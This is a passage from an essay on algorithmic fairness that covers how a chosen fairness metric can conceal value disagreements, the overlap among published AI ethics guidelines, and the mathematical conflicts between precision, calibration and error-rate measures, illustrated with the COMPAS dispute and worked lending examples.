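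The analysts describe the test in a technical appendix. The managers trust them on statistics and assume that the choice of test was a statistical matter. The lender then announces that its model has passed a fairness test, which conceals the disagreement over what counts as fair, even if everyone involved acted in good faith. The critics who wanted equal chances for creditworthy people hear that the model is fair, and a refused applicant in group B cannot find out that the model would have failed a different test.

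Real cases resemble parts of this sequence. Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019) observe in *Roles for Computing in Social Change* that designers often choose what to measure for practical reasons, such as the savings from using data they already have. They also report that the four-fifths rule began as a guideline for spotting possible discrimination but has become a target. Some practitioners enforce it strictly while neglecting other kinds of bias.

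Jacobs and Wallach describe a company that presented its choices as technical. Northpointe developed COMPAS, a system that US courts have used to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The company defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years, which counts false arrests and leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest. It still called this kind of risk assessment "an objective method" in its documentation. Jacobs and Wallach reply that measuring always involves assumptions and that calling it objective obscures the values in those assumptions. Such examples show that each step can happen, but not how often all the steps happen together.

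### Why institutions under suspicion like numbers and audits

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and professionals turn to strict numerical rules largely when outsiders do not trust their judgment, although people often see quantification as a sign of experts' power.

Porter (1996) restated the argument a year later in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, using American accountants as an example. In the 1920s and 1930s, some leading accountants insisted that a company's figures were often misleading without interpretation, and that the public should rely on professional opinion. Regulators feared that investors would lose confidence, so they pressed for standard categories and largely won. Porter notes that legal accounts can still be thoroughly misleading, and that accountants still make many judgments behind "the appearance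 of merely performing routine computations".

A lender under suspicion is in a similar position. "Our experts have studied the model and think it is fair" may be better informed, but "the model passed the four-fifths rule" is easier to defend because it seems to leave no room for favouritism. Porter doesn't treat this as simple deceit, because a rule does limit what people can do, even when they keep some discretion in applying it.

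Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made a related argument about auditing in *The Audit Society* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, auditing spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. He observed that auditors often can't judge the work itself, so they check the organisation's systems for controlling it. Organisations learn to keep records that auditors can check, and the public may feel reassured whether or not the work has improved.

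A fairness auditor could likewise confirm that a lender has a written policy, a manager responsible for it and a log of test results, without asking whether the four-fifths rule was the right test. Power's argument is hard to prove or refute because thorough and superficial audits can produce similar paperwork.

### What opponents can do with a number

Porter's best-known example also supports the other side. The US Army Corps of Engineers built dams and waterways, and the members of Congress who oversaw it were eager for projects in their districts and seldom examined its calculations closely. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits would exceed its costs before anyone could authorise it.

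The rule gave opponents something to attack. Electricity companies disliked competition from public dams, and railways disliked competition from canals. Both sent representatives to the hearings, where they made the Corps explain its sampling, its forecasts of freight and its assumptions about interest rates. They won few of these disputes, but the Corps found it much harder to rely on its own discretion.

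An even longer fight concerned the Kings River in California, where the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation both wanted to build the same large dam. A presidential directive gave the project to whichever agency's speciality, flood control or irrigation, would bring the greater benefit. Each agency calculated benefits in its own way, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the dispute lasted more than a decade. The agencies' struggle had become a dispute about how to measure benefits, but they fought openly. To avoid such fights in future, the government moved towards uniform methods and hired economists to apply them.

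Porter believes that officials introduced cost-benefit methods to contain or bypass public debate. For a time the methods had nearly the opposite effect, because the opponents included wealthy industries and a rival government agency. Unlike a refused loan applicant, these opponents had the resources to check the arithmetic.

### Measures as claims that people can test

The strongest reply to the concealment argument builds on this history. Critics can do little but disagree with a lender's claim that its model is fair unless the lender also states a definition and a formula they can examine.

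Jacobs and Wallach treat a measure as a set of assumptions about the thing it stands for, and those assumptions can turn out to be wrong. Many US school districts, for example, have used changes in pupils' test scores to measure how effective teachers are. One test of a measure is whether it gives similar results when the thing it stands for has probably not changed. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Another test is whether the measure agrees with other good evidence. Sarah Wysocki received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents.

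Jacobs and Wallach also consider the effects of using the scores. Teachers began to teach to the test, and one widely used model consistently gave lower scores to teachers in schools with more poor and non-white pupils. Critics would have had much less to check if a head teacher had simply called someone ineffective.

These tests produce degrees of support. Jacobs and Wallach say that validity is "not a yes/no box to be checked", which makes it hard to use as a checklist item. Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS scores would probably match those of other systems that count arrests, because they share the same flaw.

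The tests cannot be used to choose between rival meanings of a word. A measure may capture equal approval rates perfectly, but that is no reason to reject a different meaning of fairness. Jacobs and Wallach therefore ask people to state which meaning of fairness they are measuring.

Researchers have taken up the approach, for example in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies it to language models used as judges in evaluations. But *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that people who evaluate AI in practice still pay limited attention to whether their instruments measure what they are supposed to. It also credits Jacobs and Wallach with demonstrating that fairness metrics routinely fail to measure what they should. That goes too far, because Jacobs and Wallach argued from a handful of examples and did not survey the field.

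### What a formula forces people to decide

Abebe and colleagues make a more political case for precision. Social workers must act in "the best interests of the child", and employers say they want "the most qualified applicant", but people can use such phrases for years without defining them. A computer model needs explicit inputs and an explicit goal, so somebody has to choose them, and others may then be able to object.

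One of their examples concerns subsidies for households that might suffer a sudden loss of income. Suppose there is money for only one household. Without help, the first has a 30% chance of falling into hardship and the second an 80% chance. A subsidy would cut the first household's risk to 5%, or the second's to 70%.

| Who gets the subsidy | Expected number of households in hardship | Risk to the household in most danger |
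|---|---|---|
| First household | 0.85 | 80% |
| Second household | 1.00 | 70% |

An official who wants to minimize total hardship should help the first household, and one who wants to protect whoever is in most danger should help the second. Both could describe their policy as helping people in need. Abebe and colleagues report that these two goals can rank households for help in exactly opposite orders. An official who relies on the phrase may never notice the choice between them, but would have to make it to write a formula.

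In US bail hearings, for example, the legal question is whether a defendant will flee or commit violence before trial. Many of the tools that score defendants predict something broader, such as whether they will miss a court date, which people often do because they lack transport or mistake the time. Critics could point out that a high score exaggerates the danger because they knew what the tools predicted, whereas a judge who privately considers someone "high risk" never has to say which risk she means. More than a hundred civil rights organisations have opposed the tools in their current forms or raised serious concerns about them.

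Abebe and colleagues say that a formula only creates an opportunity for debate. The people who write it may keep it secret, and it tends to leave out values that are hard to quantify. Some people also object to using a model for a particular decision at all, and a better measure will not resolve their objection.

In the lending example, the reply succeeds if the lender publishes the whole table, explains why it chose the four-fifths rule, and lets people contest the choice. Critics could then ask why the lender refuses 40% of creditworthy applicants in group B. If the lender publishes only the formula, a statistician might work out what is missing, but most applicants would not. If it treats the test as a trade secret, nobody outside the company benefits from the test's precision.

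Jacobs and Wallach recommend measurement, though they also warn that mathematics can hide a choice of values from the people affected. The two positions are compatible if people explain what an attribute means in ordinary words before they introduce a formula.

### Keeping several measures at once

Another way to avoid hiding the choice between conflicting measures is to keep them all, as Dai and Xiao (2025) propose in *Embracing Contradiction*. The usual response is to pick one or remove the conflict. The paper discusses measures of the same attribute that no model can fully satisfy together except in trivial cases, as mathematicians have proved for some common fairness measures.

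They give three reasons. Each measure reflects a moral view that some people hold, so dropping one leaves those people unrepresented. Several measures also capture more of a complicated concept, just as a range of tests shows more about someone's intelligence than an IQ score alone. And developers who optimise a system for several goals are less likely to end up with one that exploits the quirks of a single score. Much of their evidence for this last reason comes from tasks such as image analysis, where the goals do not represent rival ideas of fairness, so that reason is the least relevant here.

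Dai and Xiao anticipate the objection that the benefit comes from diversity, not contradiction. They accept that consistent measures would be better if they could represent everyone, but think people's values conflict too much for that.

Under this approach, the lender would report the 83% ratio alongside the refusal rates of 10% and 40%, instead of only announcing a pass. Somebody would still have to decide whether the lender may use the model. Dai and Xiao propose a tolerance range for each measure. If the range allows a gap of 30 percentage points between groups' refusal rates, the lender passes, and if it allows 5 points, the lender fails. The dispute over what fairness means therefore becomes one over how wide the range should be. They acknowledge that the right width depends on the stakeholders' priorities, the law and the risks in each setting.

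Their proposed "Metric Provenance Sheet" addresses concealment more directly. It would state what each measure captures, where it falls short, and whose values it reflects or omits. A refused applicant could then learn that there were alternatives, but she would also need to know who chose among them.

### The case for leaving a word vague

Exposing a disagreement can do harm. Gallie hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would argue better, because they would see rival views as a permanent source of useful criticism. But he also considered that people who realise they will never convert their opponents might stop arguing and try to eliminate them. He answered that people willing to do this want quick victories anyway. Even so, a committee that needs its members to keep cooperating may reasonably prefer not to take that risk.

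Legislators often face the same choice. Abebe and colleagues point out that many laws are broad because no majority could agree on a more specific plan. Broad wording also lets a decision-maker consider facts that nobody foresaw. A rule that children should always live with the higher-earning parent would be clear and easy to check, but a social worker who followed it would greatly harm some children.

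A vague term can also acquire meaning through cases, as "reasonable care" has in the law of negligence. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a drinks manufacturer could owe a duty of care to a woman who drank a ginger beer a friend had bought her. The judges didn't have to decide what the same duty would require of a bank that gives a credit reference or of officers who guard young offenders, questions the House of Lords ruled on in 1963 and 1970. A precise rule about bottled drinks would have settled the first case equally well but been little use in the later ones.

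A list of attributes might develop in the same way, but "reasonable care" did so because judges published their reasons and lawyers could compare each new dispute with earlier ones. For AI, Mittelstadt calls for case studies of systems in use, from which people could specify principles and build up precedents. He notes that companies' development work is largely closed to outsiders. Where it stays closed, the people who decide what a vague word means are hard for others to scrutinise, and their individual biases may affect the decision more. The published reports on Upstart's model are closer to what a system of precedents would need, because another lender and its critics can read the monitor's reasoning and argue about whether their own case is different.

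## Do the lists agree in more than words?

Companies, governments and campaign groups have published hundreds of lists of principles for AI, and many of them look alike. Since 2019, several research teams have collected these lists and counted how many include each principle. Their counts are the main evidence for the view that people around the world are coming to agree on what AI should be like.

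### Eighty-four documents, eleven principles

The best-known count comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). No database of AI guidelines existed, so they searched web pages that collect links, ran Google searches and followed references in the documents they found. By April 2019 they had 84 documents.

One researcher then attached a short label, or code, to every relevant passage. Of the 3,457 codes, 1,180 concerned ethical principles, and two researchers grouped those into eleven broader principles.

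| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | 87% |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | 81% |
| Non-maleficence | 60 | 71% |
| Responsibility | 60 | 71% |
| Privacy | 47 | 56% |
| Beneficence | 41 | 49% |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | 40% |
| Trust | 28 | 33% |
| Sustainability | 14 | 17% |
| Dignity | 13 | 15% |
| Solidarity | 6 | 7% |

No principle appears in all 84 documents. The first five each appear in more than half, which Jobin and colleagues describe as an emerging convergence, but fewer than half may contain all five. Eleven documents leave out transparency, 16 leave out fairness, 24 non-maleficence, 24 responsibility and 37 privacy. These 112 omissions are enough for every document to lack at least one of the five. Some documents do contain them all, including the European expert group's guidelines, but it is impossible to tell from the totals how many.

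The headings are also broad. "Justice and fairness" covers ideas such as non-discrimination, accessibility, plurality, reversibility and redress. A company that promises to remove bias from its data and a charity that demands a right of appeal are therefore both counted under the same heading.

### What the documents mean by the words

Jobin and colleagues also read the passages behind their totals and found that the documents differ on what a principle means, why it is important, which issues and people it applies to, and how it should be put into practice.

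The documents interpret justice, for example, in different ways. Some treat it as the absence of unwanted bias, others as respect for diversity, and others as the chance to challenge a decision or as fair access to AI and its benefits. A lender could remove unwanted bias by correcting its training data and still deny people fair access by not lending in poor districts.

People can agree on a principle while differing over why it matters, which is called an incompletely theorized agreement, but their reasons can affect what the principle requires. Most documents call for transparency in order to reduce harm and improve AI, some call for it for legal reasons or to win trust, and a few connect it with democracy. A company that wants its customers' trust might publish a friendly explanation of its model, while somebody trying to prevent harm would need the error figures.

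The documents rarely define responsibility, and they variously assign it to developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry. They also differ on whether an AI system could be accountable in the way a person is. The intended beneficiaries of AI range from a company's customers to "all sentient creatures".

The lists differ on how to put their principles into practice. Support for audits comes mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while companies mostly suggest technical solutions. Some proposals also conflict. Collecting larger and more varied datasets may reduce bias, but it is hard to combine with giving individuals more control over their data.

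Two of the three researchers, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, later reviewed 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) and again found no principle common to all of them. They reported that the documents tend to agree on generic principles but "sharply disagree over the details of what should be done in practice".

Jessica Fjeld and colleagues found higher figures in *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They grouped the contents of 36 documents into eight themes, and found fairness and non-discrimination in all 36 documents, privacy and accountability in 97%, and transparency and explainability in 94%. They too noticed that definitions varied. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) repeats one of their examples. A 2018 Chinese white paper allows for AI to gather more information about people than they have consented to share, whereas an Indian discussion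 paper calls for the public to become aware enough to give effective consent. Both documents discuss privacy, so a count of themes does not show this difference.

### Larger collections, many of the same documents

Corrêa and colleagues thought that earlier samples were too small and favoured well-known documents, so they gathered 200 documents from 37 countries, in five languages. Team members each read a share, and one person then reviewed all their work to make it consistent. The team found at least 17 recurring principles. However, they had started with a list of principles taken from earlier reviews, which they later refined and expanded. The list helped them look for the same things, but it also made them more likely to find what previous researchers had found.

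The largest of these studies, *Mapping AI Ethics* (Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, 2024), used software to analyse the words. It considered 730 documents and kept the 436 that were in English and made recommendations about AI. The share of these that mention fairness depends heavily on the search terms. Some form of the word "fair" occurs in 72% of the documents, but the share falls to 48% with the keywords "fairness", "algorithmic fairness" and "bias". With keywords for justice and fairness taken from Jobin and colleagues, it is only 18%, or 78 documents.

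Gornet and colleagues also used software to cut the texts into short segments and group words that tend to occur together. The main groups corresponded to technical writing, law and regulation, and business and innovation. When they narrowed the collection to documents about fairness, the same broad groups remained. They concluded that fairness had become a common term in every area of AI ethics, though possibly with several meanings. Explainable AI, by contrast, remained a mostly technical subject.

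Gornet's doctoral thesis, *From trustworthy AI to technical standards* (2025), summarises the analysis of the 436 charters, which found that some principles still belong to particular kinds of organisation while others have spread everywhere. She adds that organisations use charters to communicate and exert influence. If she is right, a company may choose a popular word because it is popular, which would make the choice weak evidence of what the company believes.

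These studies draw on many of the same documents, so they are not independent confirmations of one finding. Gornet and colleagues included only documents listed in an earlier review or repository. Their collection contains 88% of the documents they attribute to Jobin and colleagues and 86% of those they attribute to Fjeld and colleagues. Corrêa and colleagues started from two public repositories, one of which, run by AlgorithmWatch, contains 74 of the documents in the Jobin collection. Later researchers therefore partly re-read the same texts with different methods, which is a useful check on the coding but adds less new evidence of agreement than the growing totals suggest.

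### Why separate authors might choose the same words

Even within one collection, the documents are not all independent, because some organisations appear more than once. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (Hagendorff, 2019) found fairness, justice or non-discrimination in 17 of 21 guidelines. Three of the 21 were annual reports from the AI Now Institute, a US research centre, and two were versions of one document from the engineers' association IEEE. Counting each of these organisations once would give 14 out of 18, so the share would fall only from 81% to 78%.

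Shared authorship is harder to correct for. The 84 documents include *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls et al., 2018), whose thirteen authors include Effy Vayena, one of the three researchers who did the counting. Luciano Floridi and several of his co-authors also sat on the European Commission's expert group, whose guidelines are another of the 84. Similarities between two lists are unsurprising when the same people helped to write both. None of this suggests that the researchers counted dishonestly.

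Organisations also copy each other and the law. *Value Pluralism in the AI Ethics Debate* (Rudschies, Schneider and Simon, 2021) quotes the French data protection authority's observation that companies' ethical statements may only restate legal standards. A principle such as privacy could be common because many countries have privacy laws. A company may still believe in a principle it copied, but if fifty companies adapt the same list, counting their endorsements doesn't show how many of them thought about the principles for themselves.

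The collections also over-represent rich countries. Organisations in the United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 documents in Jobin and colleagues' collection, while African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies. Jobin and colleagues could include only texts in English, German, French, Italian or Greek, and they acknowledge that their searches may have favoured English. Corrêa and colleagues' larger collection covers six continents, which reduces the problem, but it too is limited to documents available in the five languages the team could read.

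### What a majority rule leaves out

Researchers often call a principle "core" if most documents mention it. Rudschies and colleagues object that this treats frequency as a measure of ethical importance. They compared four reviews that had each proposed a core set. Only one principle, justice and fairness, appeared in all four.

They also examined 40 English-language guidelines themselves, dating from 2016 to 2019. Public bodies wrote 14, experts wrote 14 and private companies wrote 12. Together, the guidelines mentioned 49 principles. The table converts some of the published percentages into numbers of documents.

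| Principle | Public (of 14) | Expert (of 14) | Private (of 12) | All (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 12 | 13 | 10 | 35 |
| Non-discrimination and fairness | 13 | 11 | 9 | 33 |
| Explainability | 13 | 12 | 6 | 31 |
| Accountability | 11 | 12 | 7 | 30 |
| Freedom | 10 | 9 | 0 | 19 |
| Democracy and rule of law | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 |
| Contestability | 7 | 8 | 1 | 16 |
| Sustainability | 8 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
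| Dignity | 6 | 7 | 0 | 13 |

Privacy is common in all three groups. Public bodies and experts often list freedom, but no company does, so it falls just short of a majority. Without the twelve companies, freedom would appear in 19 of the remaining 28 documents, democracy in 16 and contestability, meaning people's ability to challenge a decision, in 15, so all three would pass a majority test. A researcher who includes more companies will therefore find a shorter core, even if nobody's views have changed.

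The principles dropped in this way are often the ones on which the groups differ. Anyone who reads only the core set will see little sign of a dispute between companies and public bodies over freedom or democracy. A principle that few groups have taken up yet can also be dropped. Fjeld and colleagues said that people often asked them why sustainability was not more prominent in their results, and they answered that too few documents mentioned it for it to count as a theme.

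Rudschies and colleagues suspect that companies prefer principles for which laws or technical solutions already exist, perhaps because other principles would restrict their business. The pattern fits this explanation, but it rests on twelve documents. Company guidelines also tend to name fewer principles overall, and a company may omit a principle without rejecting it. Five of the twelve mention human rights in general, which include freedom. Counting words can therefore exaggerate disagreement as well as agreement.

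### Asking people which system is fair

Experiments can test more directly whether people who share a word reach the same verdicts. In *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness* (2019), Srivastava, Heidari and Krause showed people pairs of imaginary algorithms, with each algorithm's predictions and the true outcomes, and asked which one discriminated more. The researchers chose each new pair based on the previous answers, so that a few questions would reveal which mathematical definition of fairness best matched a person's choices.

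One scenario concerned predictions of crime and the other predictions of skin cancer. In both, the simplest definition of fairness best matched the views of the participants as a whole. It requires equal rates of positive predictions across groups, which in lending would mean equal approval rates. It remained the best match when the researchers explained the more complicated definitions. This is some evidence that ordinary people lean towards a common meaning of fairness, though many individual participants could still prefer a different definition.

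Harrison, Hanson and colleagues found that room to be large. In *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models* (2020), they asked 502 online workers to compare two models for deciding which defendants should get bail. One model treated racial groups equally in one respect but unequally in another, and the other did the reverse. They tested accuracy, false positive rates, outcomes and whether the model considered race.

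Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, but no preference was overwhelming, and for every pair a substantial minority strongly preferred the less popular option. Participants also distinguished an "unbiased" model from a "fair" one, which the reviews of guidelines put under one heading. Even when most of them considered a model both fair and unbiased, they did not agree that a court should use it instead of a human judge.

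This resembles the test of giving two sides the same systems and comparing their verdicts, but the participants were members of the public with nothing at stake. Lenders and campaigners who had argued over real cases might disagree more, or might have learned to compromise.

### Do principles predict decisions?

Medical ethics offers a different test, because its four principles are older and better known. Page (2012), in *The four principles*, studied 94 first-year psychology students at the University of Queensland to see whether the weight people give each principle predicts what they think about particular cases.

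Katie Page used the four principles of Beauchamp and Childress and added confidentiality and truth-telling, which those authors include under autonomy. The students compared the six in all 15 possible pairs, saying which principle in each pair mattered more and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. A standard calculation turned each student's answers into six weights that add up to 1. If a student cared equally about all six, each weight would be about 0.17.

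On average, non-maleficence received 0.25, truth-telling 0.12, and the others 0.15 or 0.16, but students differed widely. One student gave non-maleficence 0.48 and confidentiality 0.02, while another gave them 0.07 and 0.47.

The students also judged four cases in which principles conflict. In one, Jehovah's Witness parents and doctors faced a decision about a blood transfusion for a child. In another, a doctor's right to confidentiality conflicted with possible harm to his patients. The other two concerned fertility treatment and a patient's wish to die. For each case, students rated how ethical the described action was and whether they would do the same.

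The weight students gave each principle did not measurably predict how they judged the cases. If general principles guided these judgments, students who gave autonomy a high weight should have judged the transfusion case or the end-of-life case differently from those who gave it a low one. Across six principles and four cases, the correlations ranged from −0.17 to 0.12, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one, and none was statistically significant. The weights also did not predict what students said they would do themselves.

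Page concludes that people say they value the principles but do not use them directly when making decisions. Her data support a weaker claim, because the study could easily have missed a modest link. With 94 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to count as significant. The students also compared the principles inconsistently. They averaged 0.32 on an index where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is random, and the method's inventor recommends no more than 0.10. Page found that removing the most inconsistent students left the average weights unchanged, but that does not show that each student's weights were accurate enough to predict anything.

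Her other explanation is that the details of a case change how much each principle matters to people. An earlier study of Israeli social workers, by Landau and Osmo, supports this. Of the participants, 45% ranked the protection of life first, but they changed how much weight they gave their principles from one case to the next. This is close to what Jonsen and Toulmin said about the commissioners who agreed on cases. Beauchamp and Childress could accept it too, since they expect people to balance the principles again in each situation. But if the balance changes from case to case, knowing that two people endorse the same list, or even rank it in the same order, is little help in predicting whether they will reach the same verdict.

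None of these experiments compared people who had adopted a list with people who had not, so they cannot show whether adopting one makes people's verdicts more similar.

### The step at which agreement stops

Raphael Max argues that commentators on AI ethics often mistake agreement on labels for agreement on content. He thinks a principle is useful for criticism only if it specifies what would count as meeting it or failing to. Few of the principles in these collections meet that standard. Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines left several principles undefined or did not connect them to the requirements that would put them into practice.

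The counts show agreement only at the first of the four steps from a list to a verdict, the choice of attributes. Even that agreement is partial, because no principle appears in every document of the Jobin collection and companies leave out several that public bodies favour. The same research mostly documents disagreement at the second step, the choice of a definition. The counts provide almost no evidence about measures or thresholds, since a document that says only that AI should be fair contains neither to compare.

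## Does mathematics force a choice between meanings of fairness?

A system can be fair by one popular measure and unfair by another, as a dispute over a US court tool showed in 2016. Researchers soon proved that the same conflict can arise in other systems too. Philosophers and lawyers still disagree about whether the proof means that anyone has to choose between rival meanings of fairness.

### The COMPAS dispute

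In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, Northpointe's system for scoring how likely a defendant is to reoffend, was biased against Black people. Its reporters had used Florida's open-records laws to get the scores of 18,610 people in Broward County, where officials used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters then searched court and jail records to see who had been arrested again within two years.

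The scores run from 1 to 10, and Northpointe labels 1 to 4 as low risk. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the source of the analysis below, counts any score of 5 or higher as a flag.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
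| Not flagged, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had flagged Black people almost twice as often as white people. Among those who were arrested again, it had failed to flag white people far more often than Black people.

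Northpointe replied in July 2016 that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A flag was right about equally often for Black and white defendants, so a judge could give it the same weight for both. ProPublica answered that the judges were Northpointe's main customers and that "things look very different when analyzed from the perspective of the defendants".

Both sides' figures were correct and came from the same counts. Northpointe measured how many of the people COMPAS flagged went on to reoffend, while ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had been flagged.

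*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its cutoff date for screenings incorrectly, which inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The precision figures in the table are therefore too high. The mistake hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Four ways to compare groups

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) defined the measures each side had relied on, and a fourth that is common in hiring and admissions.

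| Measure | What must be the same in every group | What it means for a lender |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of people the system flags | It refuses the same share of applicants in each group |
| Equal precision | The share of flagged people who have the predicted property | A refusal is justified equally often |
| Calibration | The share of people at each score who have the property | A given score means the same risk for everyone |
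| Equal error rates | The false positive rate and the false negative rate | Good borrowers have the same chance of refusal, and defaulters the same chance of a loan |

Calibration and equal precision sound alike, but scores can be calibrated without being equally precise across groups. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 50%. Everyone it refuses in the first group has a 90% risk, and everyone it refuses in the second has a 60% risk. The scores can be perfectly calibrated, but precision will be 90% in the first group and 60% in the second.

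Equal selection rates conflict with accuracy when groups have different base rates. If 50% of one group and 20% of another would default, a lender with perfect foresight would refuse loans to exactly those shares of each group. Dai and Xiao cite a proof that if the selection rates are equalised, the two groups' overall error rates must add up to at least the gap between their base rates, which here is 30 percentage points. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, raise a different objection to the best-known test of this kind, which is that it often picks out practices that do not need further scrutiny and misses others that do.

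Chouldechova set aside equal selection rates because she thought they were hard to justify for predicting crime. Her main result concerns the two measures that ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about.

### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

The result follows from counting the people a system wrongly flags. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people have the predicted property. The system misses a share of them equal to its false negative rate (FNR), so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.

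Precision then determines the number of wrong flags. At 80% precision there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones, and in general there are (1 − precision)/precision wrong flags for each correct one. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the (1 − p)N people who lack the property gives the false positive rate (FPR):

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both, and the first depends only on the base rate. So if the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the system never flags anyone wrongly.

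In the example below, group 1 is the 1,000 loan applicants used earlier to define these rates, and group 2 has fewer defaulters.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Rightly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

For group 1 the formula gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group 2 it gives 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. A borrower who would repay is therefore four times as likely to be refused in group 1 as in group 2, even though a flag is equally reliable in both groups and the lender catches the same share of defaulters in each.

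The lender could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly refusing another 120 people in group 2, for a total of 160 out of 800, or 20%. If it still catches 160 defaulters in that group, precision there falls from 80% to 50%.

The lender could instead lower group 1's rate of wrong refusals to 5%, which allows only 25. To keep precision at 80%, it could then make only 100 correct refusals, so it would lend to 400 of the group's 500 defaulters. With a better model, it might refuse 400 defaulters and wrongly refuse only 25 people, but precision would then be 94% in group 1 and 80% in group 2.

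The same arithmetic accounts for most of what ProPublica found. In its data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS's overall precision of 61% and overall false negative rate of 37% had held in both groups, the formula gives false positive rates of 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, close to the actual 45% and 23%. Northpointe therefore could not have removed the gap just by equalizing the other two measures.

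However, these base rates are calculated from arrests, and Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that such data may be flawed. If the police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, the true base rates are closer together than the recorded ones, and part of the conflict comes from errors in the data.

### The theorem for risk scores

Many systems give each person a probability instead of a simple flag. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for these. They considered three conditions:

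- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 30%, 30% have the predicted property, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property get the same average score in each group.

For scores, the two balance conditions are the equivalent of equal false negative and false positive rates. The theorem is that no way of assigning scores can meet all three conditions unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

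The lending groups show why. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so the average must be 50% in group 1 and 20% in group 2. Suppose that in group 1 the future defaulters average 70% and the good borrowers 30%, which gives the required 50% overall. Balance requires the same two averages in group 2. But only a fifth of that group would default, so its overall average would be 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%, almost twice its actual risk. Other averages fail too, unless every defaulter scores 100% and every good borrower scores 0%, which is perfect prediction.

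When base rates are equal, a lender can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that would be useless for choosing borrowers. More informative scores may also meet them, but are not guaranteed to.

The theorem applies however people produce the scores, so a loan officer who estimates risks by instinct faces the same limits as a computer.

### When near-equality is enough

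Few regulators would insist that two percentages match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that relaxing their conditions slightly does not remove the conflict, because scores can come close to meeting all three only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. They did not work out how close these must be in practice.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found in *The Possibility of Fairness* that if precision and the two error rates may each differ between groups by up to five percentage points, solutions exist for gaps in base rates of up to 10 points, and sometimes 20. The number of possible solutions rose with precision, from 7,554 at the lowest level they examined to 10,007 at the highest.

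They also tested real data on exams, loans, diabetes and other subjects. A computer program looked for a set of people to select that would roughly satisfy all three measures, with the requirement that at most 70% of its selections could be correct. Of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of dividing people into groups, only 3 had no workable selection of any size.

The level of the base rates mattered as well as the gap between them. In the results of a German exam in Ukraine, the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones, and no selection worked. In data on New Yorkers' commutes, the gap between racial groups was slightly larger, but the base rates were closer to 50%, ranging from 49% to 69%, and the program found solutions whenever it selected between 5% and 55% of people.

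These results are weaker than they may look, because the program had access to everyone's true outcome and could choose exactly which people to select wrongly in each group until the rates matched. A lender doesn't know who will default. Bell and colleagues showed that suitable selections exist, but not how to build a model that would make them. Dai and Xiao, who defend keeping several inconsistent measures, cite the study as covering 18 datasets, but it used five.

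The tolerance is again a matter of judgment. Bell and colleagues suggest that a gap of 2, 5 or even 10 percentage points in false positive rates might be acceptable, depending on the use. How much a five-point gap matters also depends on the rates themselves. Rates of 41% and 46% are nearly the same, but with rates of 1% and 6%, good borrowers in one group are six times as likely to be refused.

Approximation therefore removes the conflict in some cases, so the lender can satisfy people with different ideas of fairness at the same time. In other cases it only makes the conflict smaller, and they still have to decide how much inequality in each measure to accept.

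### Does fairness require any of these measures?

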